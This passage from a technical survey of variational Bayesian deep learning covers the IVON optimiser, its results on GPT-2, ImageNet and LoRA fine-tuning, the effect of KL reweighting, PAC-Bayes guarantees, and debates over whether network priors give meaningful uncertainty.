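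### What direct training for prediction loses

The posterior variance of $f$ grows for inputs unlike the training data, so it can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Training $q$ directly for the predictive score makes the variance represent the size of the residuals instead, and it may then be small for an unfamiliar input.

Procházka measured this by mixing familiar test inputs with inputs from another source and ranking them all by the variance of $f$. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input from the other source ranks above a randomly chosen familiar one. Random ranking would score 0.5. The refit in the last column keeps the features of the directly trained network and fits an ordinary Bayesian linear regression to them.

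| Familiar and foreign inputs | Posterior covariance | Trained for prediction | Refit on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs and news texts | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Faces and other photographs | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Red and white wines | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

On familiar inputs, direct training improved forecasts by 0.06 to 1.28 nats, so test log-likelihood alone would have hidden the loss in detecting unfamiliar inputs. The refit recovers most of that loss, so the features still contain the information needed for detection. A user can therefore keep two covariance matrices for the same last layer, one for forecasts and one for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

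Direct training is not always better on familiar inputs either. On the ship propulsion data, which contain almost no noise, exact Bayesian inference in the last layer had a test loss about 5 nats lower than direct training. Some of that difference may come from a minimum variance that Procházka imposed on the directly trained $q$ for numerical stability.

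## Performance of variational training on large networks

Much of the evidence so far comes from models small enough to compare with an exact or nearly exact posterior. Larger networks rarely have such a reference, so researchers compare variational training with ordinary optimisers and ensembles on test data. Before 2024, variational training usually performed worse. On CIFAR-10, for example, Tomczak and colleagues' mean-field network had an error of 22.9%, compared with 15.3% for ordinary training, and Izmailov and colleagues' mean-field network was two percentage points less accurate than an ensemble.

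One research group, Team Approx-Bayes, kept working on the mean-field Gaussian. Its *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2* recounts that the group matched the performance of ordinary training on ImageNet in 2019, found an easier way to estimate curvature in 2020 and won a competition in approximate inference in 2021. The resulting optimiser is IVON (improved variational online Newton). *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that IVON matches or outperforms Adam, the most widely used optimiser for large networks.

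### How IVON works

IVON fits the same kind of $q$ as Bayes by Backprop, with a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\bar\ell(w)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per training example and $\lambda$ is a setting called the effective sample size. With $N$ training examples, this is the negative ELBO divided by $N$, except that the KL term has a weight of $N/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = N$ gives the ordinary ELBO.

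For each weight, IVON stores a running average $g$ of the gradient and a running average $h$ of the curvature of $\bar\ell$. The user also chooses a weight decay $\delta$, a learning rate $\alpha$ and two averaging rates, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and set $w = m + \sigma\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the minibatch gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss at $w$.
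3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,\varepsilon/\sigma$.
4. Update the two running averages:
$$g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g, \qquad h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \frac{(1-\beta_2)^2(h - \hat h)^2}{2(h+\delta)}.$$
5. Move the mean, after correcting $g$ for having started at zero:
$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{g + \delta m}{h + \delta}.$$
6. Set the standard deviation to $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$.

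Bayes by Backprop also computes the product $\hat g\,\varepsilon$, but uses it as a gradient to move $\sigma$ a small distance at each step. IVON divides the product by $\sigma$ to estimate the curvature, averages these estimates and uses their average to calculate $\sigma$ directly. The formula in step 6 is the condition derived earlier for the best variance, with a prior variance of $1/(\lambda\delta)$.

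Each curvature estimate is very noisy. If the loss is $cw^2/2$, the true curvature is $c$ and the estimate is $c\varepsilon^2 + cm\varepsilon/\sigma$. The second term averages to zero but can be very large when $\sigma$ is small, so $\beta_2$ has to be very close to 1. Single estimates can also be negative, and a negative $h + \delta$ would make step 6 impossible. The last term in the update for $h$ prevents this by ensuring that $h + \delta$ never falls by more than half in one step.

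Adam also computes one gradient per step and stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. IVON's main extra work is drawing the noise. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, timed IVON on a language model with 7 billion weights. Computing the loss and gradient took 316.3 milliseconds per step, drawing the noise took 1.8 and updating the weights took 1.0. Predictions from the mean weights take as much computation as predictions from an ordinary network, but averaging over ten draws from $q$ takes ten passes through the network.

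### GPT-2 and ImageNet

Shen and colleagues trained three versions of the language model GPT-2 from scratch, with 125, 355 and 773 million weights, on 49.2 billion tokens of web text. They compared IVON with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. According to Team Approx-Bayes, IVON lowered the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, by about 0.2 to 0.4. At a perplexity of 15, a decrease of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.02 nats per token. The gain is modest, but earlier variational methods had struggled even to match ordinary training.

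On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, IVON was around 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than both AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and its probabilities were better calibrated. SGD is the stronger baseline here because AdamW tends to overfit in long training runs on images.

Team Approx-Bayes report that averaging forecasts over more draws from $q$ greatly improves the log-likelihood but hardly changes the accuracy. The mean weights alone therefore provide most of the accuracy, and averaging mainly corrects the confidence of the forecasts.

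The group also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and showed them photographs of flowers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The SGD network was confident about both the CIFAR-10 images and the flowers, whereas IVON's predictions were clearly less certain for the flowers. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG fell in between, and Bayes by Backprop separated the two kinds of image worst. Team Approx-Bayes do not consider the results conclusive enough to reject dropout or SWAG. IVON and Bayes by Backprop both use a mean-field Gaussian, so the difference between them must come from the optimisation or the settings, not the approximating family.

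Such results depend on the training set-up. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025), which proposes a competing optimiser, reran IVON and got different final results. It attributes this mainly to using a batch size of 128 instead of 50 and holding back a tenth of the training data for validation.

### Fine-tuning language models

Most later work uses IVON to adapt pretrained language models. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. A 2024 paper by Cong and colleagues used this method on Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, and *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) used it on the newer Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. Both papers average their results over six sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

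| Model | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss (nats per question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B | AdamW | 76.1% | 21.8% | 2.24 |
| | IVON, mean weights | 78.9% | 17.2% | 1.60 |
| | IVON, ten draws | 77.8% | 10.6% | 1.11 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 76.3% | 20.2% | 2.01 |
| | SWAG | 77.2% | 8.1% | 0.60 |
| | Laplace | 75.7% | 7.3% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
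| | IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| | IVON, ten draws | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |
| | BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| | BLoB, ten draws | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| | Laplace | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |

BLoB is a version of Bayes by Backprop for LoRA. The Laplace results use a structured curvature matrix rather than a diagonal one. IVON has the highest accuracy on both models, and its improvement over AdamW comes entirely from using the mean weights. Averaging over ten draws lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on Llama-2 and 0.1 on Llama-3.2, but it reduced calibration error and loss on both.

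IVON's probabilities are better than those of Monte Carlo dropout but worse than those of SWAG, BLoB and the structured Laplace approximation. On WinoGrande-S, a set of questions with two possible answers, the averaged IVON forecast for Llama-3.2 was right 72.5% of the time but had a loss of 1.04 nats. Assigning 50% to both answers every time would result in a loss of 0.69. BLoB and Laplace were slightly better than that, at 0.67 and 0.60.

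The accuracy gain also depends on the baseline. It was 2.8 points in the 2024 paper, which used AdamW settings from earlier work, and 1.3 points in the 2025 paper, which searched for AdamW's best learning rate but also used a different language model. In the 2025 experiments on these questions, Cong and colleagues also pruned the 10% of trained weights with the largest variance under $q$. This improved calibration considerably, so part of the calibration gain comes from pruning and not directly from variational training.

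When a model writes out its answer, draws from $q$ can add variety. Cong and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5, another model with 3 billion weights, on school mathematics problems and took a majority vote over 32 answers. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights and 68.7% with eight answers from each of four draws from $q$. Most of the gain again came from the mean weights, but the benefit of using several draws grew as the number of answers increased to 512. On a Python programming benchmark, AdamW had the best score on two of the four measures.

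On unfamiliar questions, calibration improved much more than accuracy. Llama-3.2 was trained on elementary science questions and then tested on college-level questions in five subjects. Its accuracy was 42.1% with AdamW, 42.4% with IVON's mean weights and 41.8% with ten draws. The corresponding calibration errors were 34.2%, 13.1% and 12.0%, so the mean weights alone provided nearly all of the improvement.

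Variational training can improve the mean weights because it computes the loss at randomly shifted weights. For small shifts, this adds about $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \sigma_j^2 h_j$ to the loss on average, where $h_j$ is the curvature of the loss in weight $j$. Training therefore favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) studies this preference. Cong and colleagues hypothesise that it prevents overfitting on small datasets, but note that the reasons for IVON's success are not fully understood.

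Some results combine IVON with other methods. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) used it to train models that answer questions about images. For one model, ViLT, all the variational results use both Monte Carlo dropout and draws from $q$, so they do not show what $q$ contributes alone.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem and learns from whether they are correct. A standard method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) uses draws from IVON's $q$ to make the answers more varied. Its most successful version, C3PO, divides each group of 16 answers among four draws.

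Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average score of one model with 7 billion weights rose from 43.0% with GRPO to 44.0% with C3PO, and that of a second model of the same size rose from 45.4% to 46.9%. If the stated standard errors are independent, these gains are about 1.5 and 2.9 standard errors. The errors reflect variation between answers rather than between training runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A simpler version with a single draw per step scored 42.7% on the first model, slightly below GRPO. C3PO also needed an additional correction to keep training stable.

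*Train for Many, Update with One* (2026) also uses IVON for reasoning problems that a model may attempt several times. Its loss is a failure score between 0 and 1, and its KL term is weighted by $1/\lambda$. Neither this score nor the GRPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of a fixed dataset, so these objectives have the form of a reweighted ELBO but are not lower bounds on the evidence for any training data.

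### Which runs optimise the ordinary ELBO

Shen and colleagues set $\lambda = N$ for ImageNet, which gives the KL term its full weight, but they do not report $\lambda$ for GPT-2. Because the GPT-2 loss is an average over tokens, the ordinary ELBO would require $\lambda$ to equal the number of distinct training tokens, which is in the billions. Venkatkrishna and colleagues describe $\lambda = 10^9$ as common, but without the value used for GPT-2, it is unclear whether those runs gave the KL term the right weight.

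The fine-tuning settings are known and depart much further from the ordinary ELBO. The next table combines the values of $\lambda$ from Cong and colleagues' 2025 paper with the standard training-set sizes. RTE and QQP are tests of language understanding on which they trained a smaller model, DeBERTa.

| Training run | Examples $N$ | $\lambda$ | KL weight $N/\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | 1 |
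| Llama-3.2, WinoGrande-S | 640 | 500,000 | 0.0013 |
| Llama-3.2, BoolQ | 9,427 | 1,000,000 | 0.0094 |
| DeBERTa, RTE | 2,490 | 5,000,000 | 0.0005 |
| DeBERTa, QQP | 364,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.073 |

Cong and colleagues acknowledge that setting $\lambda$ above $N$ gives a colder posterior. Because the prior variance is $1/(\lambda\delta)$, raising $\lambda$ with a fixed positive weight decay also narrows the prior, so it cools the whole posterior, not just the likelihood. In their 2024 paper, they recommend the smallest $\lambda$ at which training remains stable.

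The starting value of $h$ partly explains why a large $\lambda$ is needed. The 2025 experiments used 0.005, and with $\lambda = 500{,}000$ this gives each weight an initial standard deviation of about 0.02. With $\lambda = 640$, the number of examples in WinoGrande-S, the standard deviation would be up to 0.56, and noise of that size would probably overwhelm the small matrices that LoRA trains.

The starting value can also influence the final variances. The 2024 experiments used $\beta_2 = 0.99999$ for 10,000 steps, after which the starting value still has a weight of about 90% in the running average. In the mathematics experiment with Qwen-2.5, which took about 2,800 steps, the weight is 97%. New estimates can still change $h$ if they are much larger than the starting value, but otherwise the variances largely reflect the user's choice of starting value. Cong and colleagues chose it by watching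 the average variance during the first few steps and adjusting the starting value if the average changed a lot. They list the need to set this value and $\lambda$ well as a practical limitation of IVON.

Weight decay and data augmentation also affect what the bound means for the ImageNet run. Team Approx-Bayes advise using the same weight decay as for Adam, which indirectly fixes the prior. For example, a weight decay of 0.0001 with $\lambda = 1.28$ million implies a prior standard deviation of 0.088. Shen and colleagues do not describe their data augmentation. If they used any, as is usual for ImageNet, the objective may not be a bound for the original model.

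Shen and colleagues report no value of the ELBO or the evidence for any network, so the gap is unknown even where $\lambda = N$. The ELBO could be very low. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, and guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives the ImageNet labels a log probability of −8.9 million nats. If the curvature $h$ were ten times the weight decay for every weight, narrowing $q$ would by itself add 19 million nats to the KL term. The ELBO would then be below the log probability from uniform guessing, however accurate the network was. The actual ratio may be smaller, and computing the ELBO from the trained $m$ and $\sigma$ would show how low it is.

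### Independent comparisons

The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning studies whose numerical results appear above share authors with the original IVON paper. Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, compared IVON with ensembles on TabICLv2, a network that uses a table of labelled examples to predict the labels of new rows without further training. They trained versions with 1.5 to 9 million weights on artificial tables of up to 1,024 rows, then tested them on 30 real datasets. The table shows the relative improvement in the log score from averaging.

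| Weights | Ensemble, 1,000 rows | IVON, 1,000 rows | Ensemble, 10,000 rows | IVON, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.10% | 2.48% | 2.65% | −0.24% |
| 2 million | 2.89% | 0.65% | 2.56% | −0.04% |
| 7.5 million | 2.67% | 0.44% | 2.82% | −0.14% |
| 9 million | 1.69% | 0.18% | 1.81% | −0.06% |

The IVON columns compare 64 draws from $q$ with the mean weights of the same network, so they measure only the effect of averaging, not any advantage of the mean weights over ordinary training. The ensemble columns compare an ensemble of eight separately trained networks (four at the largest size) with its average member. Averaging over $q$ helped less as the networks grew and did not help at all on tables larger than those used in training. Eight draws did about as well as 64, so too few draws does not explain these results.

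Hülskamp and colleagues explain the difference by noting that members of an ensemble usually reach separate peaks of the posterior, while draws from IVON's $q$ stay around one. Predicting with an ensemble of eight takes as much computation as predicting with eight draws from $q$, but the ensemble requires eight training runs. They also tempered the posterior, because artificial training data are unlimited and the ordinary posterior would eventually shrink until its draws were practically identical.

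*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) suggests the same for a different variational method. It found that, on ordinary test images, only ensembles were more accurate than a single network, and they needed much more memory. On corrupted images, the variational method also improved accuracy, and it gave better uncertainty estimates than ensembles.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison was even less favourable, with IVON and Bayes by Backprop usually performing worst, but it used much smaller networks than the language models above.

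IVON can also fail on very small networks. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) trained a network with 83 weights on 200 examples and searched over IVON's learning rate, averaging rate and weight decay. Training still failed for 14 of 20 random seeds, while the paper's own method gave a usable posterior every time. However, on one seed for which the paper gives both results, IVON predicted better outside the training range, with a loss of −0.40 nats compared with 0.54 for the paper's method. Team Approx-Bayes say they now rarely have difficulty tuning IVON.

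## Arguments over what the predictions are worth when the bound is loose

A network trained on the ELBO, or on a reweighted version of it, almost never comes with an estimate of the gap, and people disagree about how much this matters. Some defend the network's forecasts without appealing to the exact posterior. Others argue that the uncertainty in the forecasts has no clear meaning unless the bound is tight. Still others argue that even the exact posterior would not give it a clear meaning, because the priors are arbitrary.

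### Testing on held-out data

The simplest defence of the predictions is that a user can test how good they are without knowing the evidence, the gap or the training objective. A trained $q$ gives a probability to every possible output at every input, and the average score of these probabilities on examples held out of training is an unbiased estimate of their score on new data from the same source.

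This estimate can be precise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on 10,000 held-out examples is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95% probability, however many weights the network has. If the user chose a temperature on the same examples, the measured score will be somewhat too good, and a fair test needs fresh data.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, also judge a method by its predictions rather than its weights, but they compare the predictions with those of the exact posterior. They point out that a second draw adds little to the average if it gives a function similar to the first, so a few networks with different functions can approximate the exact prediction better than many draws from one peak. On a small regression problem, they used 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo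 as a reference. Between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks came close to the reference, while a mean-field $q$ was far too confident. More draws from $q$ hardly reduced its error.

Even on familiar data, held-out scores can be identical for forecasters who would learn different amounts from a new observation. Suppose one forecaster knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, so they score the same if every test case is the first toss of a new coin. But the second forecaster would learn from that toss which kind of coin it is, while the first would learn nothing about the coin. Active learning depends on this difference, so a good average score does not show that the spread of $q$ is suitable for choosing new examples.

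The argument also requires test data from the same source as the data the network will be used on. A score on familiar inputs is no evidence of how well the network predicts on unfamiliar ones, and a score on one kind of unfamiliar input applies only to that kind.

### A guarantee that holds for any $q$

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the error on new data using only the training data. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, discuss one that goes back to McAllester. In its usual form, it applies to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. Let $R(w)$ be the expected loss of a network with weights $w$ on new data, and $\hat R(w)$ its average loss on $N$ independent training examples from the same source. With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ over the draw of the training data, every $q$ satisfies

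$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[\hat R(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\epsilon)}{2N}}.$$

The first term on the right is the average training error of networks drawn from $q$. The square root allows for overfitting, and it grows as $q$ moves away from the prior $p$ and shrinks as data accumulate. $q$ may depend on the training data in any way, as long as $p$ does not. The bound therefore holds whether $q$ comes from the ELBO, a reweighted objective or an optimiser that stopped early. It doesn't contain the log evidence or the gap, and it holds even if the model is wrong.

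With 50,000 training examples and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the logarithm is 9.1. If networks drawn from $q$ have an average training error of 2% and the KL divergence from the prior is 5,000 nats, the square root is 0.224, and the bound guarantees an error of at most 24.4% on new data. Keeping the square root below 0.05 would require a divergence under about 241 nats. In the earlier example of a hundred thousand weights, the divergence was about 193,000 nats, which makes the square root 1.39. The bound is then vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1.

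A guarantee can also be tight for a useless network. If $q$ equals the prior and its networks guess at random among ten classes, the allowance is only 0.95 percentage points, but the guarantee is only that the error is at most 91%.

Even a good guarantee covers the average error of individual networks drawn from $q$, while users normally average the forecasts of several networks. When a majority vote is wrong, at least half of the networks are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the average error. In the first example, this doubles the guaranteed maximum error to 48.8%. A squared-error score for the class probabilities avoids the doubling, because the averaged forecast never scores worse than the separate networks do on average. The log score has no upper limit, so this form of the bound does not apply to it.

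The requirement on the prior rules out some of the methods described earlier. The data-emphasised ELBO violates it by learning the prior variances continuously from the training data, so the bound would need a further correction. A user may still try 100 prior variances fixed in advance and keep the best, which adds only $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, to the numerator. Centring the prior on weights trained for another task is also allowed if that task used separate data.

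In Wilson and Izmailov's account of earlier work, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for fully connected networks on a two-class version of MNIST, but the bound became vacuous when the labels were random. This was unavoidable, because a network that fits random two-class labels perfectly still has an error of 50% on new ones. A valid bound must therefore allow a gap of at least 0.5 between training and test error. With 50,000 examples, the posterior's divergence from the prior would have to be about 25,000 nats or more. Wilson and Izmailov object to relying on such bounds because concentrated priors and smaller models improve the guarantee but do not necessarily give the best predictions.

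### A different target instead of a failed approximation

The case for generalised variational inference begins with the exact posterior. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, note that the exact posterior is itself the solution of an optimisation problem: among all distributions over the weights, it has the lowest expected training loss plus KL divergence from the prior. They generalise this to

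$$q^* = \arg\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(w, x_n, y_n)\Big] + D(q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

In what Knoblauch and colleagues call the Rule of Three, the modeller chooses a loss $\ell$, a divergence $D$ and a set of allowed distributions $\mathcal{Q}$. The solution is the exact posterior when $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $D$ is the KL divergence and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all distributions. Restricting $\mathcal{Q}$ to a tractable family gives ordinary variational inference. A KL weight of $T$ corresponds to $D = T\,\mathrm{KL}$, which is a valid divergence for any positive $T$.

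The exact posterior is the right target if the prior expresses the modeller's best judgement, some setting of the weights reproduces the true process, and computation is unlimited. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that none of these assumptions holds for large networks. For example, a standard Gaussian prior treats the weights as independent and has a single most likely setting, but good weights in one layer depend on those in the next, and many settings work equally well. On this view, the $q$ produced by a reweighted objective is a posterior in its own right, and its failure to match the exact posterior is not in itself a fault.

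The framework distinguishes between replacing the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior and replacing the one from $q$ to the prior. Knoblauch and colleagues compare the two on 100 observations from an equal mixture of two Gaussians whose centres are unknown. Exchanging the centres leaves the model unchanged, so the exact posterior has two peaks. When a mean-field $q$ minimised a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence, to the exact posterior, its peak fell between these two, at a locally worst setting of the centres. Using the same divergence to penalise distance from the prior placed $q$ at one of the good settings, as did ordinary variational inference, and both predicted well. The example has only two unknowns, but it supports the claim that changing the penalty alters the uncertainty without harming the fit.

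The main weakness of the argument is that it allows a reweighted objective without showing that any particular one is right. In the regression with ten observations, if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution, KL weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 give the fitted function standard deviations of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.71 at the training input. All three are legitimate solutions under the Rule of Three. Choosing among them requires held-out data or a belief about the prior and likelihood, neither of which the framework supplies.

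Knoblauch and colleagues also derive the rule from axioms, but the first axiom already requires a posterior to minimise expected loss and distance from a prior. Someone who wants $q$ to represent the exact posterior has no reason to accept this requirement as sufficient. The axioms also permit posteriors that depend on whether the data arrive together or in batches. Knoblauch and colleagues consider this freedom desirable, whereas Pituk and colleagues count such dependence as a failure to act like a Bayesian model.

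*Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems via Optimal Transport* (2026) takes a more traditional position. It adopts the Rule of Three to adapt inference to a problem, but still describes solutions in restricted families as variational approximations.

Wilson and Izmailov defend tempering on Bayesian grounds. Critics complain that a cold posterior counts the data more than once. Wilson and Izmailov argue that choosing a prior by the model evidence also uses the data twice, yet Bayesians widely accept that practice. Their argument shows that the complaint is applied unevenly, but not that either practice gives reliable uncertainty estimates. They acknowledge that choosing the prior this way can lead to miscalibrated forecasts.

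Their other argument is that people use few draws, and a few draws from a cold posterior might approximate the ordinary Bayesian average better than a few draws from the ordinary posterior. The average of ten draws from a standard Gaussian in ten million dimensions lies about 1,000 units from the true mean, and cooling the distribution to $T = 0.01$ reduces this distance to 100. However, predictions average the outputs of networks rather than their weights, so an error in the average weights need not carry over to the predictions.

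### What gives the spread its meaning

The main argument against relying on these networks concerns inputs far from the training data. Under the exact posterior, the forecasts spread out where networks that are plausible given the prior and the data disagree. When the gap is small, the spread of $q$'s forecasts has nearly the same meaning, because Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between them and the exact posterior's forecasts to at most $\sqrt{\text{gap}/2}$ at every input. With a gap of 0.02 nats, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most 0.1. Once the gap reaches 2 nats, the inequality guarantees nothing. Without another argument connecting $q$ to the posterior, its spread at an unfamiliar input may reflect the approximating family, the temperature or the starting values instead of what the data leave undetermined.

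However, part of the gap is harmless. A $q$ that covers only one of many equivalent peaks has a large gap in weight space but may still give exactly the right distribution over functions. The argument is stronger when it refers to the KL divergence between the two distributions over functions, which never exceeds the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence. Nobody can compute this divergence for a large network either, so there is still no such justification for trusting the predictions.

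In the regression with ten observations and 1,000 weights, the exact posterior variance of the fitted function is eleven times as high at an input at a right angle to the training input as at the training input itself, but the best mean-field $q$ gives the same variance at both. A detector that flags inputs with high variance would separate the two perfectly with the exact posterior and do no better than chance with $q$. Tempering cannot fix this, because it changes both variances by the same factor. A suitable cold posterior does correct the forecast at the training input, so testing on held-out data similar to the training data would not reveal the problem.

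This example is deliberately extreme, and mean-field networks can detect some unfamiliar inputs in practice. IVON's predictions, for instance, were less certain for flowers than for the CIFAR-10 classes. Farquhar and colleagues' results also show that deep mean-field networks can represent rich distributions over functions. These findings are reasons to test a given network, and a successful test can justify using it on the kind of input tested, but they do not provide the general assurance that a small gap would.

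Reweighting the KL term can further weaken the connection between $q$ and the posterior. With the weight that Huix and colleagues propose for wide networks, $q$ does not narrow as data accumulate, and they conclude that it is unrelated to the usual posterior. A user could still adopt $q$ as a generalised posterior, but would need a separate reason to interpret its spread as uncertainty about the function.

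A tight bound alone does not show that the predictions are trustworthy, because the prior may already have been fitted to the data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* proves that if the prior can take any form and the variational family is flexible enough, the ELBO is highest when $q$ and the prior are the same distribution over best-fitting networks. The expected log-likelihood is then at its maximum and the KL term is zero. The posterior also equals the prior, because these networks all have the same likelihood, so the gap is zero. An ensemble whose members all fit the data as well as possible is one such distribution.

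But a single best-fitting network also meets them. In the earlier model with one two-valued weight, a prior that puts all its probability on the first value gives an evidence of 0.8, a gap of zero and no uncertainty. So what the spread means depends on the prior as well as the gap.

### Priors that are indifferent to generalisation

Gelada and Buckman criticise the prior in their 2020 blog post *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*. Large networks can fit training sets with arbitrary labels, so for any training set, one network fits it perfectly and generalises well, and another fits it perfectly but is wrong elsewhere. Both have the same likelihood, so if the prior gives them similar probabilities, the posterior does too, and more training data of the same kind will not separate them. Gelada and Buckman call such priors generalisation-agnostic and conclude that they cannot give useful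 uncertainty estimates.

Predictions can be uninformative even when the gap is zero. Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and the prior gives all 1,024 labellings equal probability. After nine labels are observed, two equally likely labellings remain, so each value of the tenth label still has a probability of 0.5. If the model has one weight for each label, the posterior weights are independent, so a mean-field $q$ matches the posterior exactly and the ELBO equals the log evidence.

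Gelada and Buckman offer an informal reason to think that real networks have such priors. A Gaussian prior gives nearby weights similar density, and training on good or corrupted labels moves the weights only slightly from their starting values, so good and bad solutions should have similar prior density. They describe this part of their argument as speculation. They also acknowledge that Bayesian networks generalise in practice, and suggest this may be because the approximations are far from the true posterior. If so, a large gap between the bound and the evidence would be improving the predictions.

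The density of a group of solutions is weak evidence of its probability, which also depends on the group's volume. Small differences in width multiply across dimensions, so a region that is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume. Wilson and Izmailov argue that solutions that generalise well tend to occupy large flat regions. These regions could contain most of the posterior probability even if some solutions that generalise badly have equal or higher density.

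### Wilson's reply

Gelada first made his criticism on Twitter, and *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) appears to answer those comments rather than the later blog post. On priors, Wilson mainly argues that the prior over functions matters, not the prior over weights. A vague Gaussian over the weights of a convolutional network gives a structured distribution over functions, because the architecture builds in assumptions about images. He also considers averaging over many solutions, rather than the prior or Bayes' theorem, to be the distinguishing feature of the Bayesian approach. Ordinary training uses only one solution, so he thinks even a crude average is usually an improvement.

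Wilson and Izmailov give several kinds of evidence that these priors are informative. They cite an earlier study in which passing CIFAR-10 images through a convolutional network with random weights raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. In their own tests on MNIST, random networks gave more strongly correlated outputs for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

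They also show that a model can fit random labels even if its prior does not make all sets of labels equally likely. A Gaussian process fitted randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images perfectly, but its test accuracy was 10.4%, about the level of guessing. With the true labels, the same model had a test accuracy of 54.3%.

Another of their experiments comes closer to Gelada and Buckman's question. As they corrupted more of the labels, the estimated evidence fell for both a Gaussian process and a residual network. If two datasets share their first part, then by the chain rule the ratio of their evidences equals the ratio of the posterior probabilities of their second parts, given the first. So if the evidence were higher with correct additional labels than with corrupted ones, the exact posterior would assign higher probability to the correct labels.

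The weakness is that both estimates of the evidence are approximate, using a variational method for the Gaussian process and a Laplace approximation for the residual network. If these approximations get worse as the labels become more irregular, the estimates could fall faster than the true evidence.

Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs by Izmailov and colleagues provide stronger evidence. If the prior favored no labeling of new images over any other, an exact Bayesian classifier could only guess, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be about 10%. The runs reached 89.6%. The chains may have missed parts of the posterior, but the result is hard to reconcile with such a prior.

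Other researchers look for a general preference for simple functions in random networks. *Why neural networks generalise*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses the claim that a function's probability falls by about half for each additional bit of complexity. A function that is ten bits simpler would then be about 1,000 times more probable. The post acknowledges that the complexity measures are only stand-ins, and that estimating these probabilities by sampling requires dividing functions into discrete groups.

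Gelada and Buckman's demand for evidence about priors remains reasonable, because a prior can favour good functions and still have the wrong scale or shape. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) built priors from patterns in the weights of trained networks and improved performance on several image datasets. These priors reduced the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in residual networks, so a better prior for one architecture may not suit another.

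Wilson's argument for averaging is strongest when the average covers different functions. Wilson and Izmailov combined several SWAG approximations, each centred on a separately trained network. As networks become wider, their test error under ordinary training can fall, rise and then fall again. A single SWAG approximation reduced the rise, while the combination removed it, even with 20% of the labels reshuffled. This supports averaging over several peaks more than using a single mean-field Gaussian.

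The claim that even a crude Gaussian is usually better than one setting of the weights also has exceptions. In the regression with 1,000 weights, the posterior mean alone predicted better at the training input than the mean-field average did.

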